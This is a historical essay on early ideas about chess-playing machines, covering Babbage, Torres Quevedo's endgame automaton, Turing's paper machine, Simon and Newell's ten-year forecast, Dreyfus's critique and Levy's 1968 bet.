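Babbage disagreed with Poe about what machines could do. In *The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge*, a chapter of his memoirs, Babbage (1864) wrote that after making many drawings of the Analytical Engine, his plan for a general-purpose mechanical computer, he looked for a new kind of problem on which to test his principles of design. He settled on a machine that could play a game of pure skill. Samuel Pizelo argues that Babbage's earlier study of games had already given him tools for designing his engines.

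He began by asking people of all ages and classes whether games of skill required human reason. Almost all said yes. Some added that if they did not, an automaton could play them, which they evidently thought absurd. A few who knew some mathematics granted that a machine might do it in principle, but denied that anyone could design one, because even simple games involve "myriads of combinations".

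Babbage argued that an automaton could play every game of skill. If it can make the right move in any position, it can also make the right move in whatever position its opponent's next move produces. The problem is therefore to find the best move in a given position. This answers Poe's worry about the opponent's will, though Babbage did not mention Poe.

He then listed the questions the automaton would have to answer. Is the position legal? Has either side already won? Can the automaton win on this move? If not, does the opponent threaten to win, and can the automaton prevent it? Can it make a move that creates two winning threats at once? If none of these determined the move, the automaton would have to look three or more moves ahead. This is recognisably a search of the game tree, although Babbage did not say how to weigh the opponent's replies at greater depth.

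Babbage was much too optimistic about the myriads of combinations. He allowed a hundred moves on each side for the longest game of chess and found that the combinations available in the Analytical Engine "enormously surpassed" those required, but he gave no figures. With Shannon's estimate of 30 legal moves per position, there are 30^200 such games, or about 10^295. A memory of 300 decimal digits can be set in 10^300 different ways, so if Babbage was counting the possible states of his machine, he may well have been right. But the machine would not have had time to examine every game.

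Babbage sketched a machine to play tit-tat-to, or noughts and crosses. He found that when two moves were equally good, the machine would try to make both at once, because nothing in its mechanism favoured either. He solved this by having the machine count the games it had won. If the total was even, it would play one move, and if odd, the other. With three equally good moves, it would divide the total by three and choose according to the remainder.

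Babbage hoped to pay for the Analytical Engine by exhibiting the game as a contest between two mechanical children, with a cock that crowed for the winner and a lamb that bleated for the loser. He dropped the plan after looking into the takings of recent shows and finding that several ingenious machines had lost money, while the most profitable attraction in years had been General Tom Thumb, a performer with dwarfism.

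A reviewer responded to the tie-breaking rule in The Spectator's *The Metaphysics of an Automaton* on 16 July 1864. He accepted that machines could carry out necessary steps more reliably than people. But he wrote that a person faced with two equally good moves simply picks one, while the automaton needs an arbitrary rule from its maker, and he thought freedom and consciousness began at exactly that point. Unlike Poe, he did not dispute Babbage's claim about games of skill. He objected only that the machine would not be choosing freely, which may be true but would not make it lose any games.

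### No solution, or no computer fast enough

Most of the people Babbage questioned could not see how a machine could play at all, while the mathematicians could see how but thought the job too big. Yudkowsky, in *Mechanical Turk (example)*, uses Poe to make the same distinction. An unbounded solution is a program that would work given unlimited computing power, and a bounded solution works on a computer that somebody could build. Yudkowsky writes that someone who knows an unbounded solution to chess might still be "47 years away from a bounded solution", presumably counting from Shannon's paper in 1950 to Deep Blue in 1997. In his view, someone who cannot state even an unbounded solution is confused about what the task involves. He puts Poe in that position and calls Poe's argument amazingly sophisticated for its time and entirely wrong.

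The distinction is sound, and it explains why Poe went wrong and Shannon did not. Shannon could describe a perfect chess program and estimate its running time. Poe had no such program in mind, and he concluded that no machine could play because he could not imagine how one would.

Yudkowsky is probably too generous when he credits Poe with spotting how explosively the number of possible moves grows. Poe wrote about uncertainty and never mentioned the number of moves, a problem that Babbage's mathematical acquaintances raised. The 47-year gap also depends on where one starts counting. Babbage had the outline of an unbounded solution in print by 1864, which would make the gap 133 years. Knowing how to solve a problem in principle is a reason to stop calling it impossible, but it helps very little in predicting when it will be solved in practice.

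### Torres Quevedo's endgame machine

The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built the first machine that really played part of a chess game. It played a king and rook against a human opponent's lone king and forced checkmate. Electrical sensors detected the opponent's moves, and a mechanical arm made the replies.

Some writers date the machine to 1912 and others to 1914, mostly because they mean different events. Torres Quevedo started work in early 1910, according to *1911-20*, a web page on his chess machines. *The Chess Player*, the museum account in Google Arts & Culture, says he built it in 1912 and presented it in Paris in 1914. Communications of the ACM places the Paris demonstration in a laboratory at the Sorbonne. The encyclopedia entry *El Ajedrecista* mentions an earlier demonstration in 1913, and the bookseller John Ptak lists a printed report from that year. Shannon's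 date of 1914 comes from a French magazine article about the machine. So 1912 is the best date for the machine and 1914 for its Paris debut.

McShane (2022), in *El Ajedrecista*, reconstructed the rule it seems to have followed. Chess players call the columns of the board files and the rows ranks. White drives the black king towards the far edge, and on each turn the machine makes the first move in this list that applies:

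1. If the black king is within the three files on the rook's side of the board, move the rook across to the other side.
2. If the rook is more than one rank from the black king, move it one rank closer.
3. If the kings are more than two ranks apart, move the white king one rank closer.
4. If the kings are exactly two ranks apart, count how many files apart they are. If the number is odd, shift the rook one file sideways as a waiting move. If it is even but not zero, move the white king one file towards the black king. If it is zero, advance the rook one rank and give check.

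Suppose the white king is on d6, the white rook on h7 and the black king on c8, where letters stand for files and numbers for ranks. White moves first and mates within four moves whatever Black plays. The kings are one file apart, so the rook moves to g7, and Black can go to b8 or d8. If Black goes to d8, the kings face each other and the rook mates on g8. If Black goes to b8, the kings are two files apart, so the white king moves to c6. Black can then return to c8, where the rook mates at once, or go to a8. After a8, the white king moves to b6, Black has to go to b8, and the rook mates.

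The rule is slow. McShane tried it from a favourable position and needed 20 moves, where his computer found a mate in 11. His 16th move does not quite follow the rule as he lists it, so the reconstruction may not be exact. Sources also disagree about whether the machine always finished within the fifty moves that chess allows. The Chess Programming Wiki, citing the chess master David Levy, says it did, while the encyclopedia entry says it sometimes took longer. They may be describing different starting positions. According to the wiki, the white king began on a8 and the rook on b7, with the black king anywhere except the two ranks nearest them. ChessBase's *Torres y Quevedo's rook endgame automaton* says the machine could win from any position, which is doubtful, since the rule depends on the rook standing between the kings.

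The machine could not play an opening, defend a position or use any other piece. Shannon considered the problem relatively simple, because explicit rules exist for this ending, but he thought the idea advanced for its time. The machine didn't prove that a whole game could be played mechanically. But it varied its moves to suit a free opponent, which refuted the arguments of Willis and Poe, since those arguments would rule out this ending as firmly as the full game. Within this ending it was also invincible, as Poe expected a true machine to be.

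Torres Quevedo understood what was new about the machine. *Essays on Automatics* (Torres y Quevedo, 1982), an English version of his 1913 paper, begins with automata that always perform the same acts, unaffected by anything outside them. Willis had thought mechanism alone could do no more. Torres Quevedo was interested in another kind of machine, which the Polish article *Koncepcja automatyzacji Leonarda Torresa y Quevedo* describes as quickly changing its action in response to circumstances.

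Torres y Quevedo did not claim that his machine could think, according to a 1915 *Scientific American* article quoted in IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo*. He held only that the limits within which thought is really necessary "need to be better defined".

When the French Academy of Sciences later elected Torres Quevedo an associate member, Time's *Science* column repeated a saying that anyone who could make a machine play chess would have little trouble making one that thinks. The same item praised the automatic checkers player at the Eden Musée in New York as a "mathematically inspired" machine that could beat the shrewdest human players, but this was almost certainly Ajeeb, which was operated by a man inside it.

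## 1941–1953: what Turing said about machine chess

By 1941 the English mathematician Alan Turing, then breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, was thinking about how a machine might play a whole game of chess. Torres Quevedo's machine could play only one simple ending. In 1936 Turing had described a universal computing machine, an imaginary device that could carry out any calculation for which someone could write exact rules. He kept returning to chess until 1953, the year before he died.

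People have claimed that Turing named a date by which machines would master chess, and that he overestimated how hard the game would be for them. Both claims need checking. Most of the evidence is in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a volume of his writings edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

### Rules of thumb and occasional mistakes

Donald Michie, a fellow codebreaker, told Copeland that Turing often talked during the war about machines that would solve problems by searching through possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb. For chess he tried out minimax, together with the rule of giving each available move a rough score and examining the highest-scoring move first. Copeland thinks the bombe, the codebreaking machine designed principally by Turing, probably influenced Turing's ideas about search. A bombe searched through possible settings of the German Enigma machine and left a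 small number for people to check by hand.

In 1945 the National Physical Laboratory in London hired Turing to design a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE. In his proposal, he wrote that it would be fairly easy to make the machine play chess, but rather badly, because chess requires intelligence and he had so far assumed that the machine had none. But he saw signs that a machine could display intelligence if its users accepted occasional serious mistakes, and he thought it could then probably play "very good chess". He didn't say how good that was or when a machine would do it.

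Turing's *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, explains more clearly why mistakes should be accepted. Logicians had proved that for certain logical systems no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. Turing argued that this did not limit machine intelligence, as some people thought, because the proof applied only to machines that never gave a wrong answer, and human mathematicians make blunders too. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Chess involves the same trade-off, because rules of thumb let a player move quickly but sometimes lead to bad moves.

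In the same lecture, Turing said it would probably be "quite easy" to write instructions that would let the ACE beat an average player. Shannon had told him of winning games by following rules of thumb, but not how good the opponents were. Turing wouldn't have considered such a win very significant. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience by altering its own instructions, and he suggested chess as a suitably narrow field for the first experiments. The opponent's moves would also give the machine regular contact with a human being, which he thought it needed to adapt to human standards. He thought a memory of a few million binary digits might be enough for real progress. That was a large memory for the time. In 1948 he put the planned capacity of the ACE at 60,000 digits and the capacity of the small computer then running at Manchester at 1,100.

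In *Can machines think?*, Bernardo Gonçalves traces Turing's interest in machine learning to a disagreement with the physicist Douglas Hartree. In November 1946 Hartree protested in *The Times* against the phrase "electronic brain", and he told the *Daily Telegraph* that the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator. Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's writings before that month, and three months later Turing was offering it as the answer to objections like Hartree's. But Copeland reports, from his interviews with Michie, that Turing had discussed learning machines at length during the war. Hartree therefore probably wasn't the source of the idea, though he may have given Turing a reason to stress it.

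### A chess game as a test of intelligence

In 1948 Turing wrote a report for the National Physical Laboratory called "Intelligent Machinery". For a machine with a brain but almost no body, he suggested games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Chess had the advantage that the machine would need only "eyes" that could distinguish positions on a special board and a way to announce its moves. Learning a language would be more impressive, because it was "the most human of these activities", but he thought it depended too much on sense organs and moving about to be feasible.

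Turing then described an experiment with a "paper machine", his term for a person who follows written rules exactly, with pencil and paper. The experiment needs two rather poor chess players, A and C, and an operator, B, who works the paper machine. C sits in a separate room and plays either A or the machine without knowing which. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell, and he wrote that he had carried out a less tidy version of the experiment. He reported that playing such a machine gave him a definite feeling of pitting his wits against something alive.

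This experiment was the earliest version of what is now called the Turing test. It doesn't measure how well a machine plays, since a program that played like a world champion would immediately be recognized as the machine. The human players have to be weak because the paper machine is weak.

In the late summer of 1948 Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised another set of rules, now known as Turochamp. Champernowne described it in 1980, and admitted that his memory of it was poor. A pawn was worth 10 points, a knight or bishop 30, a rook 50, a queen 100 and the king far more, perhaps 5,000. Each extra square to which a piece could move added a point, and castling added three. Most of the work went into deciding which moves to follow further, and the rules required following captures at least until no more were possible. Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against the system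 and lost.

Turing and Champernowne concluded that a computer would have a fair chance against a beginner. This was noticeably more modest than what Turing had said the year before about beating an average player, but the account comes from Champernowne's recollection, not from anything Turing wrote at the time.

### Why Turing turned to conversation

In 1950 Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in the philosophy journal *Mind*. In its imitation game, an interrogator types questions to a computer and a person and tries to work out which is which. Gonçalves argues that Turing switched from chess to conversation because his critics had convinced him that chess wouldn't impress the people he was trying to persuade. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda, meant to make philosophers, mathematicians and scientists take machine intelligence seriously.

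One of these critics was Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had become a professor of social studies at Manchester, where Turing then worked. On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department held a seminar on the mind and the computing machine, where Polanyi argued that people can solve problems that machines can't. He based this on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown that any consistent system of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some questions unsettled. The mathematician Max Newman answered that logic could not settle the matter and that people would have to find out by experiment.

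The surviving notes of the seminar don't mention chess. Polanyi's remark about it comes from his 1958 book, where he recalled that Turing had shown in 1949 how a machine could go on adding Gödel's unprovable sentences as new axioms. Polanyi added that a machine can play "a routine game of chess" automatically, and that it can perform any art to the extent that somebody can specify its rules. Gonçalves infers that Turing had used chess as an example at the seminar and that Polanyi had dismissed it in these terms. That may be right, but Polanyi tied only the point about Gödel to the seminar, and he could have thought of the chess example at any time in the next nine years.

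Polanyi's objection was the reverse of Poe's claim that no machine could play chess. Polanyi thought a machine could play because the rules of chess can be written down, and he therefore thought that chess revealed little about minds. But those rules don't specify how to play well, and in 1949 nobody could write that down. The word "routine" suggests that Polanyi saw the difference. Turing evidently saw it too, since the notes record him distinguishing a machine's objective from the rules it follows in pursuing it.

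The evidence is better that Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, influenced Turing. In a lecture on 9 June 1949, Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He also described Descartes's idea that one could tell people from machines by talking to them. In Turing's copy of the lecture, someone, presumably Turing, marked both passages in pencil. In the *Mind* paper, Turing quoted Jefferson's demand and answered it with an imaginary conversation in which an interrogator questions a machine about its sonnet.

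Gonçalves also gives Jefferson a large part in the story. He argues that Turing was replying to particular people and could answer them better with a conversation than with a chess game. This general account is persuasive, but I would put much less weight on Polanyi.

 

Turing had already called language the more impressive field in 1948, before either man challenged him, but he kept writing about chess. One of the sample questions in the *Mind* paper is a chess problem in which the machine has a king and rook against a lone king and finds the mate after pausing for 15 seconds. At the end of the paper, he considered whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English. He didn't know which was right and thought people should try both.

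### The paper machine of 1953

Turing's fullest account of machine chess appeared in 1953 in *Faster Than Thought*, a book on computing edited by Vivian Bowden. He began by saying that a machine could certainly obey the rules of chess or solve chess problems, and that if nobody had done this yet, it was only because they had better things to do. In fact, Dietrich Prinz, who worked for the computer maker Ferranti, had a program running at Manchester in November 1951 that solved mate-in-two problems. It tried every possible move and was considerably slower than a person. Turing also wrote that a machine could play a reasonably good game, but that a higher standard would need a more complex machine and perhaps a more ingenious designer. He believed a machine could improve with experience, but knew of no really convincing argument either way.

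He then set out rules for a reasonably good game, with the machine playing White. The search works like this:

1. Examine every legal move for White and every reply by Black.
2. After that, follow only forcing moves: recaptures, captures of undefended pieces, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmates.
3. Stop when no such move remains. Turing called this a dead position.
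4. Score the dead positions by material and work backward by minimax. Along the way, either side may decline to capture if stopping gives it a better score.

Turing's method searches every move for the first two plies and only selected moves after that, and it deals with Shannon's problem of stopping halfway through an exchange. In the material score, a pawn counts 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10, with 1,000 for checkmate. Turing divided White's total by Black's instead of subtracting, because division encourages the side that is ahead to exchange pieces. For example, if White has a full set of pieces, worth 41 points, and Black has lost a knight, the ratio is 41/38, or 1.08. Exchanging queens raises it to 31/28, or 1.11, while the difference stays at 3.

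Often several moves come out equal on material. The machine then chooses between them by a second score, which Turing called the position-play value:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Queen, rook, bishop or knight | Square root of the number of moves it can make, counting a capture as two |
| Rook, bishop or knight with a defender | 1, plus 0.5 for a second defender |
| White king | Square root of its moves, minus the square root of the moves a queen would have from the same square |
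| Castling | 1 if still possible later, 1 more if possible next move, 1 more for doing it |
| Pawn | 0.2 for each rank advanced, and 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defends it |
| Black king | 1 for a threat of checkmate, 0.5 for check |

The subtraction for the white king measures danger, because enemy pieces can easily attack a square from which a queen could move freely.

In the sample game, the machine opened by moving its king's pawn from e2 to e4, for a gain of 4.2 points. That gain can be reconstructed from seven changes in the position. The bishop on f1 now has five moves (2.2 points), the queen has four (2.0), the king has one (1.0), and the knight on g1 has three instead of two (0.3). The pawn has advanced two ranks (0.4) but lost its defenders (−0.3), and the king is more exposed (−1.4).

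Turing described the opponent only as a weak player who did not know the system. Histories of computer chess usually name him as Alick Glennie, a programmer. The machine lost. In his notes on the game, Turing called its moves 7 and 8, which pushed the pawns on the two edges of the board, "most inappropriate". The machine chose the first of these moves because the formula added 0.4 for the pawn and 0.7 for the rook behind it, which had more room. Later the machine missed a fork, in which one piece attacks two others. A fork usually wins material only after the player under attack has tried to save one of the pieces, and the machine didn't examine quiet moves that far ahead.

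As Black closed in on its king, the machine took a pawn on the far side of the board. Turing commented, "Fiddling while Rome burns." The machine then gave up a rook with check, which delayed checkmate by only one move but put it beyond the reach of the machine's search. Turing wrote, "Heads in the sand!" Black mated on move 29. This is the game in Turing's typescript. The version printed in 1953 differs from move 21 onward, but the machine loses in that version too.

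Turing called the system "a caricature of my own play" because he had based it on what he noticed himself thinking during a game. He admitted that it was useless in the endgame, which needed separate rules for standard positions, including the king-and-rook ending that Torres Quevedo had mechanised forty years earlier. He began writing a version of Turochamp for the Ferranti computer at Manchester but never finished it, so he did all his own experiments on paper.

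### Did Turing give a date?

Turing did make dated forecasts, but the ones below that carry a date are all about conversation.

| Year | Where | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | ACE proposal | "Very good chess" | No date |
| 1946 | *Daily Telegraph* | Asking a machine a question will be as easy as asking a man | "Possibly in 30 years" |
| 1947 | London lecture | A win against an average chess player | No date |
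| 1950 | *Mind* | A machine does well in a five-minute imitation game | About 50 years |
| 1952 | BBC discussion | A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | "At least 100 years" |
| 1953 | *Faster Than Thought* | A reasonably good game of chess | No date |

The 1946 figure is a reporter's paraphrase, and it is vague enough that people could disagree about whether it came true. The 1950 forecast is much more exact. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. No program managed that by 2000, so he got the date wrong.

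Turing's 1952 forecast of 100 years concerned a harder test than his earlier forecast of 50 years, which assumed five minutes with an average interrogator, so the two figures are not directly comparable. During the broadcast Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing agreed: "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." His answer implies that no machine would pass this test before 2052, and the chatbots of the 2020s make that forecast look too cautious.

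Turing gave no date for mastery of chess in the 1947 lecture, the 1948 report, the 1952 discussion or the 1953 chapter, though one may yet turn up in a newspaper or a letter. The claim that he gave one probably comes from mixing up his forecasts. He used both chess and conversation as examples of machine intelligence, and a reader who remembers his "50 years" forecast about conversation may easily apply it to chess. Another possible source is Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast, which historians often mention alongside Turing's remarks, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

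### Did he overestimate the difficulty?

Turing gave no date for chess mastery, so he can't have predicted it too late. His remarks about easier goals, which also gave no dates, were if anything too optimistic. In 1947 he thought that beating an average player would probably be quite easy, but in 1951 the first working chess program could only solve short problems. He was talking about the ACE, however, and by 1950 the laboratory had built only a much smaller version of it.

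The more interesting charge is that Turing misjudged the kind of difficulty chess poses. In 1945 he wrote that chess requires intelligence. If he meant general intelligence, he was wrong, because Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do almost nothing else. But his other writings make that reading unlikely. He recommended chess because it was a narrow field that a machine could tackle without a body or much knowledge of the world. In 1948 he suggested that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search", and by that standard a program that searches well already has some of the intelligence he meant, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. If he was using the word in this sense, his 1945 remark was true but didn't rule out very much.

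Turing also did not say that strong play required learning. He wanted machines to learn because he thought a win without learning would prove little, and in 1953 he treated playing well and improving with practice as separate questions. He proposed that the machine vary the values it gives the pieces and keep whichever values work best. Arthur Samuel of IBM added learning to a checkers program in 1955, and in 1962 it won a game against a former Connecticut champion, who then beat it six times in a row. In chess, learning turned out to be a very good method but not the only one. Deep Blue became the strongest player without learning the game from experience, and AlphaZero later learned by playing against itself.

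Turing's clearest mistake was to underestimate how much speed would improve machine chess. The mistake was mild, because he did recognize that a machine might beat its own programmer simply by looking a move further ahead, but he thought this advantage was smaller than people supposed. He estimated that a person might take 45 seconds to count the 30 legal moves in a position and a machine one second, which was reasonable for the computers he knew. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Turing had expected better play to require a more ingenious designer, but Copeland credits the progress of computer chess since Turing's day much more to hardware than to advances in AI.

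Copeland also says that Turing expected chess programming to help explain how people think, and that the work leading to Deep Blue taught us little or nothing about that. If so, Turing drew the wrong inference. But he was right about how people would react to a machine whose workings they understood. In the 1952 discussion he said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop calling what it does thinking and regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

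## 1957–1978: the ten-year prediction, Dreyfus's doubts and Levy's bet

Turing never said when a machine would master chess. Herbert Simon did, on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He gave the talk, but he had prepared it with Allen Newell and both men put their names to it. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version, made four predictions for the next ten years:

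1. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

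A chess columnist in The Spectator (1957), in an issue dated the day after the talk, reported a similar prediction from a friend, who expected a machine to play a fair game in about two years and to beat the columnist easily in ten.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. He advised anyone who wanted honour as a prophet in his own time to follow a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took him to mean that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge in turn.

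### The grounds for the forecast

Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk. Simon distinguished well-structured problems, such as scheduling a factory, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method, from the ill-structured problems that executives mostly face and solve by judgement and intuition. He claimed that researchers were finding out how people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to solve ill-structured problems, and that programmers could give the same rules to a computer.

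His main evidence was a program he had written with Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw, later known as the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. He also mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, and the ILLIAC computer in Illinois, which composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. One machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

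These programs were good evidence that heuristics could work on a computer, but they gave little basis for predicting dates, because a first success doesn't show how fast later programs will improve. Simon needed an estimate of the rate of progress to predict that programs would go from the rudiments of chess to the world championship in ten years, and he offered only a general impression that research was moving quickly. Newell had been more careful in 1955, when he surveyed the mechanisms a chess program might use and called them so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work.

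### How the four predictions turned out

None of the four predictions clearly came true by November 1967. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten. For the theorem prediction, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 contribution to an online forum, cites the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra that a program solved in 1996, also nearly 40 years after the talk.

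The other two predictions are harder to score. Simon didn't say which critics had to accept the music, or how many. A competent judge had already told him that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting, so a generous scorer might have called the prediction nearly true when he made it. But it would be hard to argue that critics in general had accepted any computer's music by 1967. Psychologists borrowed many terms from computing, but most of their theories were not programs or statements about programs, and the forum contribution describes this prediction as hard to assess.

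Simon later defended all four predictions. When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask for their source, Simon replied that he regarded them as a "highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He added that he would make them again in the same position and for the same reasons, and that "some people never seem to learn". He did not mention the dates. In another account, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he acknowledged being off by a factor of four. The chess prediction looks successful only without the words "within ten years", which made it possible to check.

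Simon also disputed the usual explanation that Deep Blue had won through speed. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) argued that speed was only part of the reason. They cited the chess knowledge that IBM's team had added and noted that Deep Blue effectively followed only four or five moves from each position. The second point is partly fair, since Deep Blue did extend some lines selectively. But much of the reduction came from alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the answer. Pruning does not require a sense of which moves look promising, which is what Simon had expected heuristics to supply.

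### How well programs played in 1957

The strongest evidence available to Simon was modest. In 1956 a group at the Los Alamos laboratory wrote a program that played on a 6 × 6 board without bishops. According to *A Short History of Computer Chess*, the program took twelve minutes to search four plies, and with bishops it would have taken three hours. It played three games. The first was against itself. In the second, a strong player gave it a queen's advantage and still won, after ten hours. In the third, it beat a young woman who had learned chess a week earlier.

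In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played on the full board and considered only selected moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon judged that it had played two "passable amateur games". They then wrote their own chess program and in 1958 described it as good in the opening but not yet fully debugged. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

### What Dreyfus said about the programs

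Most of this record comes from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a critic of AI research. In 1964 he gave an informal talk at the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Shaw had done much of their work. RAND issued the written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the following year. In it, Dreyfus (1965) quoted Simon's four predictions and compared them with the results by then.

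Dreyfus was scathing about computer chess. He wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that a machine now played poorly on an eight-by-eight board instead of a six-by-six one. The latest program, by Burton Bloom at MIT, played "a stupid game". Simon's deadline was two years away, and Dreyfus said no program could play even amateur chess, though a few pages earlier he had himself quoted the remark about Bernstein's "passable amateur games". Others remained optimistic. A Russian cyberneticist had called Simon's ten-year prediction conservative, and Fred Gruenberger at RAND thought programmers should aim higher, for a program that played better than any man could.

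Dreyfus also accused Simon of hiding the difficulties. This charge was mostly unfair. In a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), Dreyfus's colleague at MIT, pointed out that the 1962 article Dreyfus objected to described an experiment in which people followed written rules to find checkmating combinations, not a chess program. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon openly called the existing programs mediocre, and Dreyfus quoted that judgement himself.

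Dreyfus was much better at explaining why the programs were weak. Programmers used heuristics to choose which moves to search, and he observed that every heuristic so far either threw out some good moves or left too many to examine. Shannon had warned in 1950 that good moves could be thrown out, and by 1965 nobody had solved the problem.

### What Dreyfus said about limits

Dreyfus thought the difficulty went deeper than poor heuristics. Simon and Newell had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. At the start of the record, the player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then started working out moves, which he called "counting out". Dreyfus argued that the player found the rook without checking every piece in turn, because clues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, had made that area look interesting.

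One could reply that the player had searched very quickly without being aware of it. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player switched to a slow and awkward conscious method instead of continuing unconsciously until the best move came to mind. This is a reasonable question about people, but it has less force against a machine, which might find the undefended rook by checking every piece in turn, since a computer can do that in almost no time.

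Dreyfus's second argument was about evaluating positions. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks it, what defends it, whether a capture would uncover a check, and who is ahead. Some of those factors depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that the programmer must either settle for a crude definition of danger, which leads to crude play, or refine the definition until it becomes circular and the program cannot play at all. Human players avoid this problem, he argued, by making their idea of danger only as precise as each decision requires.

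Dreyfus's argument is weak where it infers crude play from a crude definition. A program does not need a complete definition of danger if it can play out the captures and calculate who comes out ahead, as Turing's paper machine had done. The deeper it searches, the less detailed its formula needs to be. Dreyfus had noted that in chess and several other fields, programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them. He took this as evidence against heuristics. It also suggested that chess programmers might succeed without imitating people, but he thought chess had too many variations for that.

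He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but not everyday activities that depend on context, such as understanding language. He put chess and Go in the fourth area, formal systems too large to calculate completely, which he thought could be programmed "to only a small extent". Significant progress there, he argued, would have to wait for a different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing example.

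Dreyfus left open the possibility that a machine could play chess. His limit applied to digital computers, and he granted that in principle chess belonged with the simple formal games. He suggested that a person who zeroed in on the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the variations would be a formidable opponent. But he also wrote that the boundary was near and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. Some later readers remember him as saying that chess was fundamentally too hard for a computer, which drops his qualifications but is not a wild distortion. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh are among those who have since examined Dreyfus's paper as a prediction, in *AI prediction case study 2*.

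Checkers was a problem for Dreyfus's classification because Arthur Samuel's program already played it well. Dreyfus put it among the simple games because, he said, a machine could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves deep. Papert replied that any of his freshmen could show this to be absurd. He took seven as a typical number of legal moves in checkers, which gives 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16, sequences of twenty moves. A machine that examined a million of them a second would need some 2,500 years. Samuel's program had to search selectively or stop early, just as a chess program did, so the difference between the two games was one of degree, not the difference in kind that Dreyfus's classification required.

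### Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. Papert arranged the game and reported with great satisfaction that the program had "very roundly trounced" Dreyfus. The SIGART newsletter, which circulated among AI researchers, printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's claim that no chess program could play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about the wording, since the sentence was in the present tense and he had written it before Mac Hack was ready. Papert asked in reply whether Mac Hack counted as a significant development. If it did, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If it did not, because it was no world champion, then the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people were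 not deluding themselves.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the boundary was near. The game itself showed only that a digital computer could beat one philosopher, and it left open whether a computer could ever play like a master.

Mac Hack still searched selectively, using a "plausible move generator" to choose which moves to follow. Greenblatt could set it to examine every move near the start of the search, which kept it out of beginners' traps, and to search more selectively further down. It also stored the values of positions it had examined to avoid recalculating them. Papert gave much of the credit to Greenblatt's tools, which made it easy to find errors and change the program. He suspected that the earlier programs had played so few games that they were still full of bugs, in which case Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers partly from programming mistakes.

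Simon's forecast was far from coming true when its ten years ran out. Mac Hack was the first program to compete in tournaments against people, and chess histories usually give its record for 1967 as three wins, three draws and twelve losses, all against amateurs. Papert was generous in calling this standard "creditably good tournament chess", since the program was better than most casual players but well below a good club player. ChessBase puts the rating of programs in 1970 at roughly 1400, more than 1,000 points below the world champion. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games.

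### Levy's bet

People continued to make ten-year forecasts after this failure. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, attended an AI conference in Edinburgh. At a party there he beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI, in a friendly game. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy said that he could not beat Levy himself, but that a program would be able to within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 against it. Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague and the host of the party, took half of the bet.

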